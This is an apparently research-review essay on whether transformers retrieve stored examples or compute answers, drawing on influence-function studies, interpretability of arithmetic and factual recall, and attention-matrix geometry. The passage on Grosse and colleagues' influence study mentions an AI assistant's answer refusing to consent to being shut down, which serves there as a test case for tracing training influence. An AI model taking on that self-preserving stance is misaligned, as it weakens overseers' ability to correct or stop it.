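The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 while w is (0, 0). If training moves w to (1, 1), their similarity becomes 1, although neither input has changed. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel hardly changes under certain training conditions, so one can calculate it before training. But Guo and colleagues note that real networks substantially outperform such fixed kernels. Much of what a network learns must therefore lie in the kernel. They still regard the result as a kind of memory, in which the network matches inputs by learned features. One could equally say that the network has learned features and the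 kernel summarises their effects.

### What happens when the model runs

The sum over examples describes how training produced the weights. By the time the model runs, training has added the terms of the sum into one matrix. In the two-step example, the layer takes a single dot product with (1.4, −0.8) and never compares the input with (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8). Domingos accepts this, and argues that the weights make it unnecessary to store and match the examples separately. Some models do search a datastore of training contexts, but engineers have to add the datastore.

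The digit classifier is a small network, but writing its middle layer as a sum over examples takes about 614 million numbers, while the layer itself has only 640,000 weights. The sum uses 384,000 inputs and 384,000 error signals, each with 800 entries.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, say that linear layers never forget their training inputs, though they may lose access to them. That is true of the list of inputs and errors but not of the matrix, since different lists can add up to the same matrix. This kind of memory also helps little in practice. When the researchers then trained the digit classifier on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Leaving the clothing examples out of the sum would restore the old accuracy, but only because it would restore the old weights, which one can't work out from the final matrix alone.

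Deleting an example's term from the sum doesn't even show what the example contributed, because the example also affected later error signals. Suppose the two-step layer started at zero, the right outputs for its two examples were 2 and 0.2, and each error signal was the right output minus the actual one. Without the first term, the output for (1, 0) is −0.6. But if the layer had been trained only on the second example, its error on that example would have been 0.2 instead of −1, and its output for (1, 0) would be 0.12. Finding an example's contribution therefore requires working out how training would have gone without it.

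### Tracing outputs back to documents

Influence functions estimate the answer to that question without retraining the model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics into deep learning in 2017. For a training document z and a model's answer q, the estimate is

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Without H, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, much as in the path kernel, but computed only at the end of training. A high score means that removing the document from the training data would make the answer less likely, not that the model retrieves the document when it answers.

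Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. A few documents had far more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many, so the models' typical answers did not come from memorising a handful of passages.

The kind of training passage that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. One example was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the largest model, the top passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew must leave, and another about a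 man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer but were about wanting to go on living or to stay.

Word order mattered at every model size. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, and reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero. A search engine that only matches words would rank both versions equally, so this result fits a one-way association better than a general measure of similarity.

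*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones by ranking 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of kinds it could usually solve. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

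| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. The data did contain some answers relevant to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents containing the answer to one of the steps, but these ranked outside the top 500.

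Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. There was no such correlation for most factual questions, or for most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, in a way that is "unlike retrieval".

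That conclusion counts against the idea that models find a similar solved problem and copy its answer. It doesn't contradict the path-kernel theorem, where any training example can count as similar if learning from it changed the output. In that sense, a page of code that calculates slopes can be a close neighbour of a slope question without containing the answer.

### How approximate the tracing is

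The formula assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which language models rarely do. Grosse and colleagues say that in practice it estimates how the model would change if one adjusted it slightly to fit a document while keeping its weights and other outputs close to their original values. They expect it to miss larger developments in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Their study and that of Ruis and colleagues covered only the MLP weights and a sample of the pretraining data, and excluded later fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents most important for reasoning could be too rare to appear in their sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

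Tests of the method have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. But when Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

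Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, carried out the first controlled test on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical construction, which showed whether the models had learned it from those sentences. The documents with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

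Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that attribution methods do worse when many documents teach the same fact, which is one reason for such failures. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, the variant of influence functions that Grosse and Ruis used ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered about 45% of them. Another variant, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

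The standard method averages over all the tokens in a document, although only a few state the fact. It also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, which are often the ones that matter. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Given these results, the figures of 55% and 30% from Ruis and colleagues may be too low, since facts often appear in many pretraining documents. Yu and colleagues also taught their model invented rules for sorting objects, which it had to apply to new cases. No standard influence method recovered more than 32% of the documents that taught those rules, even though the model had no other source for them. The lack of answers in the top documents for reasoning questions is therefore weaker evidence than the worked methods found there and the correlations between questions of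 the same kind.

Yu and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour search, which ranked training documents by how close their last-token representations in the final layer were to the question's. It did poorly in every setting, whereas an ordinary keyword search did well in all of them, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. At least in that layer, the documents from which the model had learned a fact were usually not the nearest neighbours of a question about it.

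## The view that transformers compute answers rather than retrieve them

Ruis and colleagues' conclusion that models learn procedures fits the fourth view, in which a transformer works out its answers step by step and matching against stored items is at most one of the steps. Supporters of this view cite several kinds of evidence, including evidence that models learn from examples in a prompt by something like gradient descent. Their best evidence comes from cases where researchers have examined the internal workings of a trained network and found a procedure. Such a procedure should give right answers for inputs the network has never seen, and changing one of its intermediate results should change the final answer predictably.

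### Adding numbers as angles

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed total, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a total of 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

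By then the network represented each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number n becomes n × k/113 of a full turn, and its embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. These are the values for k = 1:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 175.2° | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| 71 | 226.2° | −0.69 | −0.72 |
| 13 | 41.4° | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The attention and MLP layers then combine the first two rows, using the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

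cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.69 + 0.06 = 0.75

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.06 + 0.72 = 0.66

The result is the third row, which gives the coordinates of 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 126 steps round the circle end at the same point as 13 steps.

In the output step, each possible answer c gets the score cos(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, when c is 13. At this slow frequency, 12 and 14 score 0.998, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than they do. The trained network used five faster frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, 12 and 14 score about −2, and no other answer scores above 2.6.

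This last step is a maximum inner product search, since the model scores each of the 113 answers by taking the dot product of its stored vector with the calculated point. The stored vectors all have the same length, so the highest-scoring one is also the point's nearest neighbour. But the model calculates that point through multiplications in the earlier layers.

The procedure works on unseen pairs because training has to find the right angles for only 113 numbers, each of which appears in dozens of training pairs. Once 55 and 71 have those angles, the formulas give their sum whether or not the network saw them together in training. A table of training pairs would have no entry for an unseen pair, and copying the answer from the closest entry would usually be wrong. For 55 + 71, the entry for 55 + 70 would give 12 instead of 13.

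Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, they replaced each neuron's activity with a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the network's already tiny loss by only 3%. Keeping only the five frequencies in the final scores lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

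The same network first stored the sums in something closer to a lookup table, and only later learned to calculate them. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised training pairs without using the five frequencies. The circuit formed over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor, and the memorised part faded only after that. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to a training penalty on large weights, because the circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised pairs do. Without this penalty or a similar one, the network never learned to generalise.

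*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that changing the training settings can also lead networks to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. For modular multiplication, previous studies had found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less readable method than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the wrong choice of coordinates. If each number is written as a power of a fixed base and labelled by its exponent, the same sparse pattern appears as in modular addition, and the network multiplies by adding the exponents. Modulo 7 with a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1.

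### Addition in language models

These small networks did only one kind of sum. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers disagree about how they carry it out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number as a "generalised helix", which combines a position on a straight line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the numbers lie at 6 and 9 on the circle with period 10, and adding their angles gives 5, the last digit of 95. Adding the angles on the circle with period 100 gives 95, but 195 lies at the same point on that circle, so the position on the line is what separates the two.

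They tested whether the models use this shape by giving GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number, then replacing the representation of that number with the helix point for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2. The model's own representation of the right number raised it by 8.3, and a fitted polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. They also found that attention heads copy the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix point for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

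Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the same formulas as the small network, but they couldn't isolate the calculation, so this account is still missing its middle step. The helix point for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models, and found no single procedure for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 MLP neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough for arithmetic. Each responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many slightly raise the scores of all answers that fit. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. If a second raised the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raised those of answers below 165, 158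 would be the only answer whose score all three raised.

They sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types. On the problems that a type applied to, switching off all its neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. In Pythia, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns fitted the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

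The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle and fires only above a threshold responds to numbers with certain last digits. The helix would then describe the neurons' inputs, and the heuristics would describe how the neurons respond to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 fits this interpretation. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. An exact method would get them all right, so the mistakes are some evidence for heuristics, but a noisy version of the clock would make mistakes too. Modular multiplication also looked disordered until someone found the right coordinates, so someone may yet find a simpler description of the heuristics.

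In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder as a substitute for the model's MLP layers and traced which of its features influenced which. For 36 + 59, one path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths narrow the answer to 95. Ameisen and colleagues call features like the one for 6 and 9 "lookup table features".

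The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature adds up its inputs from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for all pairs that add up to 5 and no others. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to exceed the threshold. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four inputs, so at least one of these totals must also exceed the threshold, making the feature active for a sum of 4 or 6 as well. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem because a later layer can combine them.

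When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The rough path kept the answer in the nineties, while the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91, so the effects of these interventions are only partly predictable.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

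A memorised string such as "36 + 59 = 95" would be little help with a word problem that required the same sum. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Switching off these shared neurons quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

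They then took problems that Llama 3 8B solved when written as code or words but got wrong when written as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the model using a different one.

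The transfer is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The copied activity comes from the final token and includes layers where the answer is already readable, so the transfer may only be copying the finished answer. It shows that the shared neurons can determine the answer, but not that they work it out the same way each time. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons fitted exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, though the types assigned in any two formats overlapped by about three quarters. The results do make it unlikely that the models depend on memorised strings, since the same neurons matter whether the problem is written as an equation or a story.

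### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Some factual questions also seem to need an intermediate result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In its account, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features for saying "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the Texas features operates alongside this path.

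Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features recorded from a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The later experiments by Arora and colleagues, who suppressed "Texas" neurons in a Llama model, support the same account with a different method.

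Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the ones where it succeeded. They traced the paths in the substitute model, which only approximates the real one. The swap is the best evidence because it changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's own answer.

In the same study, the model sometimes computed an intermediate result well before using it. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding features for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but doing the same at other tokens did not. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

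### Detecting the end of a line

In the addition studies, attention mainly moves numbers to where the MLP layers can use them, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes attention heads that do part of a calculation themselves. According to the summary in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that a line of text is nearly full by rotating its representation of the characters so far relative to its representation of the line's length. Both representations lie on curves, which are simple examples of manifolds, and the rotation aligns one curve with the other.

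A simplified version with a single circle shows why a rotation helps. Let each character count for 2 degrees, so that a line length of 80 characters lies at 160 degrees. A head turns the count c forward by 10 degrees, the equivalent of five characters, and takes the dot product with the line length:

score = cos(2(c + 5 − 80)°)

The score is −0.64 after 10 characters and 0.34 after 40, and it peaks at 1 after 75. A high score therefore means about five characters are left. Faster circles would make the peak narrower, as they did in modular addition.

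Although this is an ordinary query-key comparison and could be called a search for the nearest match, the score depends on the difference between two numbers, which the head can compute only because its learned matrices apply the right rotation. Without the rotation, the score would peak when the line was already full.

### Could each step be a lookup?

Supporters of the retrieval view can reply that these procedures are made of small retrievals. The modular network first looks up the angle of each number in its embedding table. The researchers who found Claude's features for pairs of digits describe them as lookup entries, and "Dallas is in Texas" is a stored fact. Nikankin and colleagues follow Geva and colleagues in interpreting the neurons they study as keys and values, and describe the result as a combination of many memorised rules.

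The reply holds for the entries in the addition table but not for the answer. A full table of last digits needs only 100 entries, but there are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The entry for 6 and 9 works for 100 of them, including 16 + 79 and 86 + 9. It does behave like a table entry in one respect. When it was reversed, the model's answers were still roughly the right size, but its guesses spread over a range of about five. However, the entry holds only a last digit. The model gets 95 by combining that digit with a separate estimate of the sum's size, and it could do this for two numbers that never occurred together in its training data.

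Modular addition is even harder to explain as retrieval. The first and last steps can be described as retrieval, but nobody has found a table of pairs that performs the multiplication step in the middle.

The reply is much stronger in the two-step case. Suppose the model first looks up the state that contains Dallas, then uses the result, together with "capital", to look up Austin. Replacing Texas with California between the two lookups would give Sacramento, as the experiment found. The swap counts against a single lookup that uses the whole question as its key, because no memorised sentence would link Dallas to Sacramento. But two lookups in a row and a two-step computation both predict this result, so the swap doesn't favour either. The shortcut that runs alongside the two steps may well be a single memorised link.

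Even if the model works by retrieval, something has to put the lookups in order and pass the result of the first to the second. The learned weights do this, as a programmer's query does in an ordinary database. How the model stores the individual facts that each lookup would fetch is a separate question.

### Understanding and pattern matching

The dispute over whether transformers compute answers or retrieve them often merges with an older one about whether language models understand anything. Sceptics say the models continue text using statistics about which words tend to follow which. The extreme case is Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table.

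Beckmann and Queloz argue that the mechanisms found inside models make this picture hard to maintain. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects many descriptions of a thing to one feature, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to text in several languages. It understands the state of the world if it connects features into facts and keeps them up to date. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces memorised cases with the rule behind them. Their main example is modular addition, in which the network goes from memorising thousands of separate sums to using a procedure that covers them all.

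For the second kind, they rely on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers withheld all games with one particular opening from training, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still made legal moves in them. A sceptic can object that the network might contain information about the board without using it as a representation, much as a climate model contains jet streams without understanding them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a simple linear test recovers the state of every square with near-perfect accuracy. Also, when researchers changed a disc in the network's representation, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

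Sceptics also answer that a learned procedure is still a pattern. They have described what models learn as heuristics, program templates or pieces of procedural knowledge, which the models combine but do not go beyond. As evidence, they point out that models have struggled with puzzles in which the solver must discover the rule on the spot. Beckmann and Queloz accept the distinction between combining learned procedures and discovering new rules, and compare it to psychologists' distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. In their view, a procedure that no longer changes after training can still embody a grasp of the principle.

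"Pattern matching" can mean two things here. If it means matching the input against stored sequences, the modular network is a clear counterexample. If it means applying regularities learned in training, every trained network does it, and such a network may or may not also compute. The argument about understanding doesn't settle whether a network computes either, since a pocket calculator computes sums and nobody thinks it understands them.

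The sceptics' position is stronger for large models than for small ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control, from recited passages and crude shortcuts to general circuits. In logic problems, for instance, researchers found a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override that circuit. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

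Some of these mechanisms appear to use different weights. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text.

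## Do attention scores measure similarity?

Two tokens don't have to be similar to get a high attention score, but trained heads might still give similar tokens higher scores if that helps the model predict text. Researchers can check this by examining the heads' matrices, measuring where queries and keys lie, and tracing individual scores back to the features that produce them.

### The matrix behind a score

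Let x be the representation at the current position and y the one at an earlier position. With the head's two learned matrices, the query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y, so their dot product is

q·k = xᵀMy, where M = W_QᵀW_K

Only the combined matrix M affects the score. Like any square matrix, M is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ). Swapping x and y leaves the symmetric part's contribution to the score unchanged but reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's contribution. The symmetric part therefore measures a mutual relation between x and y, while the antisymmetric part measures a directional one.

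Suppose representations have only two features, one for titles such as "Aunt" and one for first names, and a head makes names attend to titles. The head's score for token x attending to token y is the strength of the name feature at x times the strength of the title feature at y.

| Current token | Earlier token | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | title | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
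| title | name | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| name | name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The symmetric part of this score is the same whichever representation comes first, but it doesn't measure similarity, since two names score zero. A representation with a title strength of 1 and a name strength of −1 even scores −1 with itself. In general, the symmetric part splits into separate directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. Agreement between two representations along a direction raises their score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

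In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) proved that a typical head has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, regardless of its learned weights. In Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters and 128-dimensional heads, every head has 128 positive and 128 negative eigenvalues. All 9,512 heads in the 14 models that O'Desky examined fit the theorem. An exception would be a head with identical query and key matrices, which would have no negative eigenvalues. Its score would be an ordinary dot product between two representations projected in the same way.

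Training does affect how large the eigenvalues are. The positive ones were larger overall in 57% of heads, the negative ones were larger in 14%, and the two were nearly balanced in the other 29%. These percentages varied a lot between models. The positive eigenvalues were larger overall in 79% of heads in one OPT model from Meta, compared with 23% in a BLOOM model of similar size.

### Two surveys of trained models

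Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared two families of transformer, encoders and decoders. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole passage and fill in missing words. Decoders, which include nearly all current chatbots, predict the next token from the earlier ones. The symmetry score in the table runs from −1 for a fully antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a fully symmetric one, and random matrices score about 0. Each score in the table is the median over a model's layers.

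| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

A "directionality" score near −1 means that a few columns of M are far larger than the rest, while no rows stand out in the same way. The term doesn't refer here to the antisymmetric part of M. The columns correspond to the earlier token, so a few coordinates of that token's representation have an outsized effect on the attention scores. This effect is generally stronger in decoders than in encoders, though the smallest BERT scores −0.79.

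Saponati and colleagues trace the difference to training. When one token helps to predict another, a training step adds to M a multiple of the outer product of their representations. In an encoder, each token helps to predict the other, so the updates come in roughly mirrored pairs and M becomes more symmetric. In a decoder, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one, so the updates aren't paired in this way. The researchers trained small encoders whose matrices started out symmetric, and these reached a lower final error than ordinary ones in five of six comparisons.

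O'Desky's survey covers only decoders and also finds a bias towards symmetry. This result and the earlier survey's can both hold if most decoder heads are slightly more symmetric than a random matrix and encoders are much more so. In each model O'Desky surveyed, between 76% and 99% of the heads are more symmetric than a random matrix would be on average, but these percentages don't show by how much. For Mistral Small, the expected symmetric share of a random matrix is 50.01%, so a head at 51% counts as above it. GPT-2, which appears in both surveys, has a median symmetry of 0.15 in the earlier one, which also puts its symmetric share slightly above one half. The surveys also differ in method, since O'Desky's measures heads individually and the earlier one merged all the heads of a layer into one matrix, in which large heads count for more than small ones.

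The agreement is less certain for recent decoders. Most Llama 3 and Mistral models score 0.00 or 0.01 in the first survey, and the second includes only one model of that generation. Nobody has explained why decoder heads lean towards symmetry. O'Desky adds that such measures don't identify what a head computes. A slight excess of symmetry is weak evidence that heads compare tokens for similarity, because so many of the eigenvalues are negative.

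### Queries that lie far from the keys

Engineers discovered that attention differs from ordinary similarity search when they tried to replace one with the other. In *RetrievalAttention*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to process long prompts faster by searching for the keys with the largest dot products instead of comparing each query with every key. Vector search software does this with an index that groups or links nearby vectors, so that a search examines only the region around the query.

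These indexes worked badly. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, an index that groups keys into clusters had to scan 30% to 50% of the keys to find at least 95% of a query's 100 best matches. Another kind, which moves step by step from key to neighbouring key, got stuck before it reached the best matches. When the researchers used some of the keys as queries instead, scanning 1% to 5% was enough. Both tests used the same software and stored vectors, so the difference came from the queries.

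The researchers then measured how far the queries lay from the keys, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the keys spread in each direction. The queries were more than ten times farther from the keys than the keys were from one another. An ordinary index is designed for queries that lie among their matches, but these queries lay well outside the whole collection of keys.

RetrievalAttention uses queries to build its index of keys. While the model reads the prompt, it produces a query at every token, and the system runs an exact search for the best keys for each query. It links keys that the same query retrieved, then discards the queries. Keys that match the same queries therefore become neighbours in the index, even if they lie far apart. Later queries need to scan only 1% to 3% of the keys.

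The next table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B. The times are for a 128,000-token prompt on one consumer graphics card, and the scores come from a benchmark of seven long-prompt tasks. Each search method also kept 640 tokens from the start and end of the prompt.

| Method | Keys scanned | Seconds per new token | Average score | Hardest retrieval task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all | ran out of memory | 50.4 | 17.5 |
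| Exact search for 100 keys | all | 0.92 | 48.9 | 8.5 |
| Cluster index, 100 keys | about 30% | 0.37 | 48.2 | 9.5 |
| RetrievalAttention, 100 keys | 1–3% | 0.19 | 48.9 | 9.0 |

On the hardest task, which asks for one entry from a long list of key-value pairs, even an exact search scored half as well as full attention. The loss must come from limiting attention to 100 keys, because an exact search always finds the right ones. With 2,000 keys, the exact search scored 14.5 and RetrievalAttention 14.0.

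Attention is nonetheless selective. On a retrieval task with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens carried 89% of the attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers. The selection also depends on the query. When Liu and colleagues kept the 1,000 tokens chosen for the first generated token when generating later ones, the share fell to 71%. Most of the weight still fell on tokens that an earlier query had picked out.

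Mazaré and colleagues found that in one head of a Llama 3 model, the queries and keys formed two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, so their dot products were almost always negative. The highest-scoring key was usually the one that pointed away from the query least. When they sorted the keys into 1,024 clusters, a single cluster could attract up to 10% of all queries. They therefore trained a small network to predict which clusters held the attention weight for a given query, instead of choosing the clusters nearest to it. For long texts, this reduced the number of keys examined to about a twentieth, with little effect on most benchmark scores.

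A head can attend to a key that points in nearly the opposite direction from the query. For example, the query (−10, 3) has dot products of −97 and −103 with the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first key gets about 99% of the weight, although its cosine similarity with the query is −0.92. Both keys have the same first entry, which lowers both scores by 100 and so has no effect on the softmax weights.

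So part of the gap between queries and keys may be harmless. Write each query as an average query q̄ plus its own deviation q′, and each key as an average key k̄ plus its own deviation k′. Then

q·k = q̄·k̄ + q′·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k′

The first two terms are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax. The last term compares what is distinctive about the query with what is distinctive about the key, and could still measure a kind of likeness. The third term, q̄·k′, raises or lowers each key's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the particular query. Nearest-neighbour search has no such term, but researchers find one when they decompose real attention scores.

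### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to do this at Anthropic. They use sparse autoencoders to write each representation as a sum of features, plus a constant vector and an error. If feature i has strength aᵢ at the current position and feature j has strength bⱼ at the earlier one, that pair contributes

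aᵢbⱼ(wᵢᵀMwⱼ)

to the score, where the w's are the features' directions. Adding up all the pairs, together with the terms for the constants and errors, gives the full score. If heads measured plain similarity, the largest contributions would come from features paired with themselves.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". Induction heads produce this prediction, as in the "Maria Okafor" example. In the first step, earlier heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores come mostly from two features, one at "Sally" for first names and one at "Aunt" for titles that precede names, much like the two-feature example above. In the second step, the final "Aunt" attends to "Sally" partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

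The researchers tested the second step by suppressing the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The model then answered with common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

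With a longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue", a single attention score adds up at least two independent comparisons. When the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself. There is little interaction across these pairs. A constant term on the query side also interacts with features for names in general, which makes these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is, without any comparison. Only the aunt-and-uncle match is similarity in the ordinary sense, because "Mary" and "the token after Mary" are different properties that the head has learned to connect.

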